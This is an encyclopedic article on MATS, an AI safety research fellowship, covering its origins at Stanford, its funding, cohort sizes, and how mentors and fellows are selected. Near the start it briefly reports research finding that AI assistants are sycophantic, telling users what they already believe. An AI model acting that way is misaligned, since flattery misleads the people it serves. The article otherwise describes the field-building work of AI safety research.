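# MATS, the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars program

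## What MATS is and how it is organized

MATS is a research training program for people who want to work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). It pairs each participant with an established researcher for 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research in Berkeley, California, or in London, and covers housing, meals and computing costs. Most participants then stay on with funding for another 6 to 12 months. The program grew out of a trial begun in late 2021 by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a Stanford University group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. An independent charity, MATS Research, now runs it. MATS counted 631 participants by September 2026, according to its home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

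AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Alignment is the part of the field that tries to make a system's behavior match what its developers and users intend. Developers train a large language model, the kind of neural network behind a chatbot, by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than by writing its behavior line by line. Alignment is difficult because a model can score well for reasons the developers did not want. For example, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, found that five leading AI assistants tended to tell users what they already believed. Human ratings probably contributed to this, since people were more likely to prefer an answer that agreed with the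 user. MATS features the paper on its home page because Meg Tong was a fellow.

Researchers approach such problems in several ways. In May 2024, MATS grouped its mentors under headings that included interpretability (studying a network's internals to work out how it produces its answers), evaluations (testing whether a system has dangerous abilities, such as sophisticated deception) and governance (designing policies and standards for AI).

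A newcomer with a mathematics degree or years of software engineering may still find no way into this work. In a forum comment, MATS co-founder Ryan Kidd attributed this to the long time it takes to train a researcher, the many people who drop out, and the shortage of people in a position to take apprentices. He argued that research skills are often taught through apprenticeship because much of the craft is hard to write down. He put MATS's acceptance rate at about 15% and said that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who could not find a better option.

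Kidd has an interest in this argument, but some fellows describe the same gap from their own side. Thomas Larsen, who took part in Summer 2022, says on MATS's home page that he would otherwise have been studying infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty, alone and because he liked math. He says he would have had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. Johannes Treutlein, from the same cohort, credits the program with matching him to Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MATS chooses which testimonials to display, so these illustrate the gap but don't show how common it is. Money is another obstacle, since a person between careers has to pay for rent and computing time. For Autumn 2026, MATS offered $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing.

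### From application to the next job

Applicants first apply to one or more tracks, which are MATS's broad research areas. MATS listed seven for the Winter 2027 cohort: Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Founding & Field-Building, and Biosecurity. The first form takes a few hours and includes a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants must be at least 18 by the start date but don't need prior experience in AI safety.

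Those who get through then choose streams. A stream is a group of fellows who work under one mentor, or one team of mentors, on a shared research agenda, which is a problem and a preferred way of attacking it. MATS now calls its participants "fellows", but in earlier years it called them "scholars". Applicants to the Empirical track take tests of coding and research judgment before they pick streams. Mentors review the applications to their own streams, often interview applicants or set work tests, and rank the people they would like to supervise. MATS makes offers through a matching process that uses both sides' rankings. On its *Summer 2025* cohort page, MATS compares applying to streams to applying to PhD supervisors. The comparison is apt because a strong general application is of little use unless a particular mentor wants the applicant.

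The main program follows, with 10 to 12 weeks of in-person research. Fellows can expect to meet with their mentor for at least an hour a week and to exchange messages more often. Most also meet weekly with a research manager on MATS's staff, who helps with strategy and obstacles to the project. The program also includes workshops and seminars. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a closing symposium, which in Summer 2025 consisted of ten talks and a poster session for all the projects.

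Fellows who want to continue can apply for the extension, which starts about two weeks after the main program and lasts 6 to 12 months. MATS accepts roughly 80% of those who apply. Those accepted work from Berkeley, London or remotely, with more independence than before. Afterward, most look for a job or start something of their own. Alumni have gone to AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to the UK government's AI Security Institute and to nonprofits. MATS says 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field. In August 2026, MATS also announced the Residency, a separate program for experienced researchers.

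### Staff, offices and legal form

Kidd is chief executive and president of MATS, and Christian Smith, the other co-founder, is chief operating officer. They previously shared the title of co-executive director, which still appears on some of the program's pages. Kidd earned a doctorate in physics at the University of Queensland and then did independent alignment research for SERI, while Smith studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford. MATS lists more than two dozen research managers on its staff page. Many hold doctorates, though often in other subjects, and their earlier careers include a decade as a US diplomat, ten years as an actuary and seven as a data analyst for a baseball team. Several came to AI safety only in the last few years, through introductory courses.

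MATS has offices in Berkeley and London, and most fellows work in Berkeley. It sometimes supports mentors from the University of California, Berkeley, but has no formal tie to the university.

MATS Research is a 501(c)(3) public charity, which means donors can deduct their gifts on their US taxes. In London it works through MATS Research UK Ltd, a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders and whose only member is the US charity. According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an older nonprofit, was the project's fiscal sponsor before 2024, receiving and managing money on its behalf. MATS's profile of an alumnus, *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*, instead ties incorporation to the Summer 2024 cohort. The published documents include a tax filing for 2023, which supports the earlier date for the legal entity, though the charity may have gradually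 taken over running the program.

Nearly all of MATS's money comes from very few donors. The cash gifts it lists for 2025 total about $20.9 million, up from about $6.2 million for 2024. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave about 74% of the 2025 total, and Good Ventures, a foundation, gave another 22%. MATS lists gifts by when they arrived, not when it spent them, so the increase partly reflects preparation for later cohorts. In a fundraising post for the 2026 programs, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800.

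### What the letters stand for

The program was originally called ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars. SERI advertised the Winter 2022-23 cohort under that title, and the program was known as "SERI MATS". MATS had dropped the prefix by the next winter's call for applications, in which it called itself "previously SERI MATS". By May 2024 the home page gave the name as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which makes theory a second subject beside alignment. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records a June 2024 grant to the charity under its name, "MATS Research".

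The current meaning of the letters is less clear. In March 2026, MATS's About page used them without expansion and described its fields as "alignment, transparency, and security", and the home page did the same in September 2026. The last expansion from MATS itself is the old one, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which the newsletter section of its site still used in May 2026. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis of the program's data, expands the name as "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security". That fits both the letters and the newer description, but the analysis is not on MATS's own site, and neither the home page nor the About page uses the phrase.

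### Cohorts and cumulative totals

MATS numbers its cohorts from 1.0 and marks an extension with ".1", so 8.1 is the extension of 8.0. Most headcounts in the table come from MATS's pages on individual cohorts (*Summer 2022*, *Winter 2023*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*). Those for Winter 2023-24 come from *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Kidd and colleagues, 2024), and those for Summer 2024 come from the alumnus profile. The exact dates come from MATS's calls for applications, including those for Winter 2022-23, Winter 2023-24 and Summer 2025.

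| No. | Cohort | Dates of program | Length | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Winter 2021-22 | from late 2021 | | | |
| 2.0 | Summer 2022 | | 5 weeks online, 8 weeks in person | 31 | 7 |
| 3.0 | Winter 2022-23 | Nov 7 to Dec 14, 2022 (online); Jan 3 to Feb 24, 2023 (in person) | 6 weeks online, 2 months in person | 58 | 17 |
| 4.0 | Summer 2023 | | | | |
| 5.0 | Winter 2023-24 | Jan 8 to Mar 17, 2024 | 10 weeks | 63 | 20 |
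| 6.0 | Summer 2024 | Jun 17 to Aug 23, 2024 | 10 weeks | about 90 | 40 |
| 7.0 | Winter 2024-25 | Jan 6 to Mar 14, 2025 | 10 weeks | | |
| 8.0 | Summer 2025 | Jun 16 to Aug 22, 2025 | 10 weeks | 98 | 57 |
| 9.0 | Winter 2026 | | | | |
| 10.0 | Summer 2026 | June to August 2026 | 12 weeks | 120 (announced) | 100 (announced) |
| 11.0 | Autumn 2026 | Sep 28 to Dec 4, 2026 | 10 weeks | | |

MATS announced the Summer 2026 figures in advance, though the unsigned analysis also lists about 120 offers for that cohort. The table has no figure for Winter 2026 because the only evidence is Kidd's stated wish to expand to 120 fellows. MATS has announced that the next cohort will run from January 19 to April 10, 2027.

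In May 2024, after five programs, MATS said it had supported 213 scholars and 47 mentors. It reported totals of 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors around the turn of 2026, and claimed over 630 researchers in August 2026.

These totals probably do not count the same kind of participant. Kidd's fundraising post called the 446 "alumni", whereas another MATS post from the same application round referred to "over 500 researchers". The mailing-list notices do not resolve the difference, since MATS (2025) gave "450+" on December 22 and MATS (2026) gave "500+" on June 3. The larger number in the winter round may already include the Winter 2026 fellows, but MATS does not define whom it counts.

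The cohort sizes raise a second doubt. The total grew by 233 people, from 213 to 446, over three cohorts. Summer 2024 and Summer 2025 account for about 188 of them, which would leave about 45 fellows for Winter 2024-25, half as many as in the cohorts before and after it. That cohort may have been small, but it seems more likely that the 446 leaves some people out. Larsen took part in both Summer 2022 and Winter 2022-23, so adding up the cohorts counts him twice, while a count of researchers includes him once. A count of alumni may also omit fellows who are still in the extension.

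In mid-2026 the MATS home page, then titled *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, listed over 527 researchers who had "trained" through the program, compared with 631 who had "participated" by September. The difference of about 100 is close to one cohort, so the later figure probably includes the Summer 2026 fellows. The totals are good evidence that MATS roughly tripled its reach in a little over two years, but they do not reliably show how many people have completed the program, and subtracting one from another does not give the size of a cohort.

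MATS itself is the source of the claim that it is the largest program of its kind. Kidd called it "the largest AI safety research fellowship and talent pipeline", citing 100 fellows twice a year. The Summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows, which supports that figure for one of the two cohorts. The show notes to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describe MATS in nearly the same words, but Kidd was the guest, so they add little independent support. Neither he nor the podcast compares MATS's headcount with that of any other fellowship. The claim is plausible for full-time, mentored research, but it would need different evidence to cover introductory courses, which can enroll many more people because they do not have to find a supervisor for each participant.

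## 2021 to 2022, from a Stanford trial to a third cohort

### The trial with Evan Hubinger

SERI began a six-week trial of the program in late October 2021. Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop, who had organized hackathons and summer research programs for SERI, ran the trial, and Evan Hubinger of MIRI was its only mentor. The three announced the trial on December 5, when it was nearly over. Longterm Wiki has a dated copy of their post, *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*.

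The organizers aimed to increase the number of people working on alignment theory. When a reader asked what that covered, one organizer described it as reasoning about alignment from first principles rather than running experiments. One example was *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper Hubinger co-wrote on how training could produce a model that pursues a goal of its own. In the long run, the organizers wanted to help people move from an introductory reading group into part-time or full-time research.

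The organizers recruited through recommendations rather than an open call. They asked mentors on AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course run from Cambridge in England, to suggest promising participants, then interviewed them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) Those they chose were paid to work 10 hours a week. They went through Hubinger's reading list, and then each wrote a post that clarified and extended a piece of existing research he had picked, usually a forum post. The organizers planned to publish 10 to 15 of these new posts between December 7 and 17 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where many alignment researchers discuss their work. They invited readers to vote and comment, but Hubinger would decide who continued to two months of original research on problems from a list he had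 written.

Hubinger therefore set the reading, chose the topics and marked the results. He would also judge whether the later research was good enough to justify running the program again. This arrangement was practical for a trial. Explaining someone else's argument is a reasonable test of whether a newcomer understands it, but a weaker test of whether they can come up with a new one.

Ryan Kidd was one of the participants. In a 2026 interview with Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, he recalled that the pilot had five people, all from the Cambridge course. That seems too few to account for 10 to 15 posts at one per participant, so he was probably counting only the people who went on to the two months of research.

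Before the trial, Kidd had run a university group in Australia for three or four years for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He visited Berkeley during the trial, met the organizers and gave them recommendations, and they invited him to help run the next cohort. Zhang then left to found the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, with the researcher Dan Hendrycks. Kidd remembers Warlop staying for one more program, though Warlop also co-wrote the announcement of the third cohort in October 2022. Christian Smith joined soon after Kidd. Kidd and Smith are co-founders of today's organization, although Zhang and Warlop started the trial.

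### Open applications and more mentors

For the summer of 2022, anyone could apply. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) listed six mentors: Hubinger, Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. MATS later counted seven for the cohort, so another probably joined after the announcement. Applicants answered questions written by each mentor they wanted to work with. The organizers extended the deadline by a week, to May 22. They still wanted applicants who knew the material in the Cambridge course, but applicants could now have learned it elsewhere.

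The organizers also made Berkeley a fixed part of the program. They had provided some office space and housing during the first cohort, and Kidd had visited, but the reading group had been online. The summer plan was four weeks of part-time online study, followed by a two-week "research sprint" to test whether fellow and mentor suited each other. Those who passed would spend eight weeks in Berkeley, from July 25 to September 16. Fellows would receive $6,000 for the online part and $16,000 for the rest, plus housing and office space.

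*SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022) announced the third cohort on October 8. The cohort had seventeen mentors, and only Hubinger, Barnes, Wentworth and Armstrong had been on the summer list. The newcomers included MIRI head Nate Soares, DeepMind's Victoria Krakovna, and Hendrycks, whom Zhang had gone to work with. Their subjects ranged from mathematical theories of agents to experiments on language models, so the program had already expanded beyond the first-principles theory of the trial.

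The organizers also gave fellows more independence. In the summer, they had preferred that fellows spend their first few months on a mentor's established agenda. According to *SERI MATS Program*, mentors would still choose the initial direction, but the organizers expected fellows to develop their own as the program continued. People could also apply with a proposal unconnected to any mentor, though the organizers warned that this route would probably be more selective. The organizers now preferred applicants with postgraduate-level technical research experience.

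### The argument for supporting many agendas

The organizers wrote in the summer announcement that they thought alignment research was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that the field had no agreed method and contained several very different agendas that might work. They wanted to support many of these agendas to "decorrelate failure", or make it less likely that all of them would fail for the same reason.

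If *n* agendas each have a probability *p* of succeeding, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, if each mentor represents one agenda with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 47% with six mentors and 83% with seventeen.

But most of that gain depends on the agendas succeeding or failing independently. Suppose they all rely on one assumption, which is as likely to be false as true, and each has a 20% chance of success if the assumption holds and none if it doesn't. Each agenda still has a 10% chance overall, but going from six to seventeen now raises the chance of at least one success only from 37% to 49%, and adding more can't raise it above 50%. These probabilities are invented, but the ceiling is a real problem, because agendas that look quite different can depend on the same belief about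 how much time is left, what advanced AI will look like or whether AI companies will use the results.

The early agendas may not have been very independent. Kidd chose the summer mentors himself, mostly because their writing had influenced him or because they spent time in the same Berkeley offices as he did. He told Haimes that this later struck him as a very arbitrary way to influence the field's future. The organizers also wanted fellows to share housing and offices because they expected this to produce new ideas. It may well have done so, but people who live and work together can also pick up the same mistakes, which makes their agendas more likely to fail for the same reasons.

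When the program secured funding for 60 fellows, about twice the summer's number, Kidd looked for a better selection method. He worried that the program's early choices could push a small field in the wrong direction for years. So he asked a group of experienced researchers whom to recruit, and then to assess those who were interested. He deliberately chose advisors whom Open Philanthropy would consult about grants. Haimes was concerned that this tied the choice of research to a funder's wishes. Kidd denied this, saying that for at least two and a half years MATS had made these decisions without consulting the funder. He acknowledged that there was more discussion in the early days about what kinds of research the funder wanted to support.

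A group of experts is better than one organizer's reading list. But if the program and its main funder rely on the same experts, both share the group's blind spots, and a researcher the group underrates has fewer places to go. Kidd says MATS also reserves room for less popular agendas, which should reduce the problem somewhat.

MATS later made a broader version of the argument. In *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) described a "portfolio approach" in which an agenda could be worth supporting for its "exploration value" even if it proved unworkable. This version is more convincing, because researchers can learn from a failed agenda whether or not the others fail too. It also gave MATS a way to divide limited places, since a new mentor's first fellow could be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth.

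The program also needed mentors to be good at judging newcomers. The organizers believed that one-to-one work with a mentor was the fastest way to learn alignment research, and that mentors' time was the main limit on how many people the program could take. So they wanted strict selection, and would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admitting a weak one. They also let mentors leave whenever they wanted.

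This makes sense when time spent on a weak fellow takes time away from a better one. But mentors learn much more about the people they accept than about those they turn away, so they may never find out that they have been too strict. In Summer 2023, mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 31%, and one mentor took nobody because they judged no application good enough. Acceptance rates alone can't show whether that mentor's applicants were weaker or the standard was wrong.

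The two halves of the argument are also in tension. If nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, it is hard to know who will be good at finding one. A mentor can tell whether an applicant understands the mentor's own agenda, and can watch them work during a research sprint, but may still reject someone whose different approach is better. Applicants could partly avoid this problem by submitting an independent proposal. The argument is strongest as a case for apprenticeship, since mentors can teach skills such as designing a study and spotting errors even if their own agenda fails.

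### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy made the following grants for the first three cohorts in 2021 and 2022. They come to about $5.2 million.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | BERI | $195,000 | First cohort |
| April 2022 | BERI | $1,008,127 | Second cohort |
| October 2022 | Conjecture | $457,380 | London extension |
| November 2022 | BERI | $2,047,268 | Third cohort |
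| November 2022 | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Third cohort |

Open Philanthropy described the first award, which combined three grants, as support for a two-month program in which students would research alignment problems under a mentor. The second award, made in April 2022, also combined three grants, and Open Philanthropy changed the amount in January 2023. For the third cohort, Open Philanthropy made one grant to BERI and three to AI Safety Support, an organization that helped people enter the field. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2022) dates the BERI grant to November 2022. The same date for the other three comes from Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support*, which copies the notice of a later award that followed up the November support.

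According to Open Philanthropy, Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, received its money for office space and operations support for the extension of a cohort that had started in Berkeley. The grant was probably for the summer fellows, because Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture* (2022) dates the award to October, a month after the summer cohort finished and before the next one began. Open Philanthropy later gave Conjecture another $245,000 for the third cohort's extension in London. The $5.2 million does not include this second grant.

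The two awards for the third cohort come to about $62,000 for each of its 58 fellows, up from about $33,000 for each of the 31 in the summer cohort. These figures are only a rough guide to cost because they leave out the extensions and other donors. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, had offered to pay the third cohort's stipends of up to $22,000 per person.

None of this money went directly to MATS because MATS was not yet a legal entity. The organizers told applicants to the third cohort that SERI, a university initiative, could not provide any funding itself. BERI existed partly to solve this kind of problem. It is a public charity that gives free services and support to university groups working to reduce existential risk, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. In a later grant to BERI, Open Philanthropy described BERI's help as "difficult or impossible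 to obtain through normal university channels". The trial's organizers had thanked Sawyer Bernath, who runs BERI, for helping with the financial logistics. Conjecture gave the London fellows somewhere to work.

### The collapse of FTX

The third cohort's online training began on November 7, 2022, the week the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had set up the FTX Future Fund, a charity that supported many AI safety projects. By November 11, the fund's staff had resigned over possible "deception or dishonesty" at FTX (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*).

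Kidd told Haimes that MATS "never took any FTX funding". The public grants support this, as they show Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund paying for the program. BERI had received $100,000 from the Future Fund by July 2022, but that was a small part of its income and nothing connects the money to MATS. Having no direct FTX grant also spared the program a legal problem. FTX later investigated $6.5 million in payments to an AI safety group as part of an effort to recover money, according to coverage linked in Haimes's show notes.

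Fellows did lose the Future Fund as a possible source of income in November. In October, *SERI MATS Program* had listed it and the Long-Term Future Fund as the two places where they might apply for money to work independently after the program.

Kidd recalled that in the summer of 2022 almost everyone could get a project funded. Many people moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, but few found jobs. He thinks MATS is one of the few projects from that time to survive. He credits its insistence on ordinary professional safeguards, such as a human resources department and a policy for handling personal conflicts, and even more its effort to understand how Open Philanthropy made decisions. These may have helped, but a simpler explanation is that MATS did not depend on FTX, and its own funder awarded it $3.6 million in the month FTX failed.

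The collapse may still have affected the next cohort, because with the Future Fund gone, more projects were competing for money from the remaining donors. Rocket and colleagues wrote that a lack of funding limited the number of fellows in Summer 2023, when MATS had 60, only two more than in the winter. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $428,942 and AI Safety Support $1.24 million for that cohort, less than half of what the two organizations had received for the third cohort. The awards could also have been smaller because money was left over from the third cohort.

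### The separation from SERI

MATS dropped SERI's name between June 6 and October 28, 2023. That spring, *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort* (2023) still presented the program as a joint initiative of SERI and BERI, and on June 6 the organizers were advertising jobs at "SERI MATS". The call for the Winter 2023-24 cohort, online by October 28, no longer used the prefix.

Dropping the name probably changed little about how the program worked, because it had already been relying less and less on Stanford. By the third cohort, outside donors funded the program, BERI was a formal partner, and fellows did their in-person research in Berkeley. Zhang had left, and neither Kidd nor Smith had helped organize the original trial.

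BERI remained the fiscal sponsor of MATS until 2024. MATS lists four payments from BERI to the new charity between January 29 and June 3 of that year, totaling $1.5 million. MATS records them as donations, but the timing suggests that BERI was handing over money it had been holding for the program.

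## 2022 to 2024, how a mentor's stream works

### How MATS chose mentors

MATS chose its mentors first, then let them choose which fellows to supervise. In their report on Winter 2023-24, Rocket and colleagues explained that they thought mentors were the best judges of who could contribute to their research. They also explained that the number of places depended on funding, which depended partly on how much funders liked the mentors.

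Would-be mentors filled in a form, which MATS's executives reviewed. For each applicant, the executives considered how much their research might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, what trusted experts thought of that research, and how much research and mentoring experience they had. The executives also considered what the applicant would do without MATS. A professor with a steady supply of PhD students, for example, would gain less from the program than someone with no way to recruit. Kidd's worry about steering a small field also applied to choosing mentors, since MATS had about 60 fellows in a field it estimated at roughly 500 technical researchers.

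These criteria excluded few people at first. In a reply to comments on Rocket and colleagues' Summer 2023 report, MATS said it had turned down only about two people who offered to mentor. The criteria probably mattered more when the executives decided how many fellows each mentor could take. Money was short, and in Winter 2023-24 most mentors got fewer fellows than the maximum they asked for.

By Winter 2024-25, MATS had turned its informal consultation of experts into a scored review. According to *MATS mentor selection*, outside advisors rated each applicant out of 10 and recommended how many fellows they should have. MATS generally accepted people with an average of 7 or more, and took some who scored between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse and correct for possible biases among the advisors. This is sensible, though it means that MATS itself decides when the experts are lukewarm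 or divided. MATS at first kept the advisors' names private so that they would rate people honestly. One commenter objected that journals had long managed without anonymous review, and MATS later published some of the names.

### How mentors chose fellows

Many mentors still wrote their own questions for applicants, as they had in 2022. In Winter 2023-24, David Dalrymple, who works on mathematical proofs of AI safety, asked applicants for their favorite definition of a stochastic hybrid system (a random process that combines gradual change with sudden jumps) and why they preferred it. Jessica Rumbelow asked what someone could learn about a model's training data just from its responses to inputs. A mentor in Summer 2023 asked applicants to spend two to four hours collecting questions that a chatbot would probably answer in a friendly but incorrect way, and another two to four hours testing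 models on them.

MATS also tried a general programming test from CodeSignal. In Winter 2023-24 it could afford tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to read every application to decide who should take one. Of the people they accepted, 40% had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants.

The CodeSignal test probably didn't help mentors find better researchers. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis that is not on MATS's own site, used data from Summer 2024 onward and found that in three cohorts, test scores predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. Mentors rated only the people who were admitted, so this doesn't show that applicants with very low scores would have done just as well. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, part of the same analysis, found that application data together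 explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. A fellow's project and relationship with the mentor probably account for much of the rest.

After the tests and interviews, each mentor sent MATS a ranked list of applicants. MATS made offers from the top of the list to fill that mentor's places, and moved down it if someone declined. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes one person's application for Summer 2024. The applicant answered written questions for 13 of the 40 mentors and received 12 interview invitations, only three of them from those 13, and five offers. The interviews were mostly 15 to 30 minutes long, and research experience close to the mentor's interests seemed to matter most. The whole process took 31 hours, with nine of the interviews in one week, and the applicant then took a different opportunity. Few people would have had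 so many interviews, but even a single mentor's work test could take a day or two.

Kidd's figure of about 15% for the acceptance rate fits both cohorts for which MATS published a full report. In Summer 2023, 69 of 461 applicants got into the online training (15%), and 60 continued to the main program (13%). In Winter 2023-24, 63 of 429 applicants reached the main program (15%), while individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33%. People could apply to several mentors, so their overall chance of getting in was better than a single mentor's rate suggests. The acceptance rate has since fallen to between 5% and 6% for Summer 2026, when about 2,200 people applied and MATS made about 120 offers.

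The number of fellows per mentor fell from 4.4 in Summer 2022 to 4.0 in Summer 2023, 3.2 in Winter 2023-24 and about 2.3 in Summer 2024. The winter ratio uses MATS's headline figure of 20 mentors, but MATS lists 23 names, perhaps because it counted a team of four from New York University as one mentor. The number of fellows also varied widely between mentors. Neel Nanda alone had 10 of the 63 fellows in Winter 2023-24.

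### Who picked the project, and how often they met

Mentors differed a lot in how much freedom they gave fellows. About a quarter of the fellows Rocket and colleagues surveyed in Summer 2023 said they had total creative control over their research direction. Another quarter took a project the mentor assigned or chose one from the mentor's list, and the rest were somewhere in between. In Winter 2023-24, mentors most often shaped a project without dictating it.

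Fellows in Winter 2023-24 reported that the median mentor spent two hours a week communicating with each of them. The average was three hours, so some mentors spent much more. In the summer, about half of the fellows said their mentor discussed only the broad outlines of the project, while the other half said their mentor got into the details. Mentors who spent more time with fellows were no more likely to get into the details.

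A fellow who wanted close technical help could end up with a mentor who offered only general advice. One winter fellow realized too late that one of their two mentors wanted them only to write code, not ask about the wider purpose. The other mentor was easier to get along with but left the research direction so open that the fellow felt mostly alone. MATS sometimes let fellows switch streams when another mentor suited them better. After Summer 2023 it also asked mentors to describe their style in a "personal fit" statement, so applicants could rule out a bad match before the program began.

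### From work test to paper in Nanda's stream

Nanda runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which tries to trace a neural network's behavior to specific internal computations. He selects scholars through a series of increasingly long research projects. For Winter 2023-24, applicants spent about 10 hours, and at most 16, on a small open problem and sent him their findings. He accepted 30 people for a month of online training, from November 20 to December 22. They read papers, programmed together and watched him do research, then did a two-week research sprint in pairs. He used the sprint results to choose 10 people for the main program in Berkeley. The pairs he accepted kept working on their sprint projects.

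Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski started one of these projects during a sprint. They wanted to know whether a method for breaking a model's internal activity into understandable pieces would also work on its attention layers, which move information between different parts of a text. The output of such a layer is a long list of numbers, *x*, and each number can be involved in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that describes *x* using a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. In its simplest form, training minimizes

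‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

where *f* lists how strongly each feature is active, and *x̂* is the reconstruction of *x* from those features. The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second penalizes using too many features, and λ sets the balance between the two. If training goes well, a person can look at the texts that activate a feature and work out what it represents.

Anthropic had already used the method on another type of layer. In their sprint, Kissane and Krzyzanowski showed that it worked on one attention layer of a tiny model. By June 2024, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) had extended the result to several families of models with up to two billion parameters. Some features tracked the nearby context, some tracked the wider context, and others helped the model continue a pattern from earlier in the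 text. The paper appeared at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning that year. MATS's page for the paper lists three of its five authors as fellows. The other two were Nanda and Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of his who now works for him.

The stream took a question from a two-week trial to a workshop paper in about six months. This is a good result, but it doesn't show how much the mentoring contributed, because Nanda had picked people who had already made progress on the same problem without much help.

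Nanda has kept the same basic design while making it longer and more selective. In *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* (Nanda, 2025), he offered about 32 people a trial period for the Winter 2026 cohort and planned to keep about eight. Each pair would get a 90-minute meeting with him every week, plus some help by message. With four pairs, that comes to six hours of meetings a week.

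Nanda argues that a little of his time can be enough because he can quickly apply skills that take years to learn, such as choosing a good problem, designing a clean experiment and knowing when to give up. These skills are slow to learn because researchers have to wait a long time to find out whether they were right. A fellow might spend a month on an idea that Nanda could reject in ten minutes. This argument is convincing for fellows who can already run experiments by themselves, but much less so for those who need help every day. Nanda warns applicants that he expects them to work independently and that he can be blunt.

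Most people who enter the trial don't get a place, and Nanda acknowledges that some find the competition very stressful. He tries to make the trial useful for the people he doesn't keep as well. In Summer 2025, five of them found other MATS mentors, and he helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. The median participant thought the trial was 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done.

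### Team streams and theoretical streams

The NYU team in Winter 2023-24 depended less on one person. Each mentor expected to lead a separate project with a few fellows, who could choose a project at the start or propose one that interested a mentor. The team promised a weekly hour-long meeting for every project, meetings of the whole stream, detailed comments on drafts, and replies to messages, usually within two days. Mentors and fellows would also help with one another's projects, so if one mentor was busy, a fellow could turn to other researchers who knew the work. The disadvantage is that four mentors have to agree on whom to admit and what to work on, whereas Nanda can run his stream as he likes.

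Selecting applicants is harder in theoretical streams. One question from Summer 2023 was whether the right mathematical description of a powerful intelligence is a "Bayesian expected utility maximizer," an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and always picks the action with the best expected outcome. An applicant can't answer this by running an experiment, so the mentor has to judge the argument itself. A sprint like Nanda's would probably reveal less here, because two weeks may be too short to tell whether a theoretical idea will lead anywhere.

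The results also differ. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, said mentoring had led to several valuable posts on the Alignment Forum and that one researcher from the previous cohort had been hired to work on her agenda. A small theoretical agenda may benefit more from one full-time researcher than from another conference paper.

### Why MATS separated support from evaluation

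Mentors evaluated fellows as well as helping them. Their endorsements affected who got into the extension, and grantmakers might also ask for their opinion of a fellow. This gave fellows who were depressed, stuck or in conflict with a colleague a reason to hide the problem from their mentor, the person best placed to help.

On December 26, 2022, Kidd argued in *Air-gapping evaluation and support* that different people should handle evaluation and support, and that they should not share what they learn. An evaluator looks for flaws, so it helps to know as much as possible about the person. Someone offering support also needs to know about flaws, but people won't reveal them if they expect the evaluator to find out. An evaluator can promise not to hold a problem against anyone, but Kidd thought such promises were hard to enforce convincingly, and that it was better to have separate, confidential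 sources of support and tell people about them.

In the comments, calebp said that evaluation in effective altruism was often less adversarial than this, because applicants were frequently open with employers and funders to help them make a good decision. Linda Linsefors replied that she used to be open about everything but had stopped, because funders had too little time to hear the full story and she rarely got a chance to correct a misunderstanding. Her point strengthens Kidd's argument because it applies even when the evaluator is fair and well-meaning. Linch pointed out that managers normally do both jobs. Kidd said that he had to balance both in his own role, and that an organization should have something like a human resources department even if its managers are fair.

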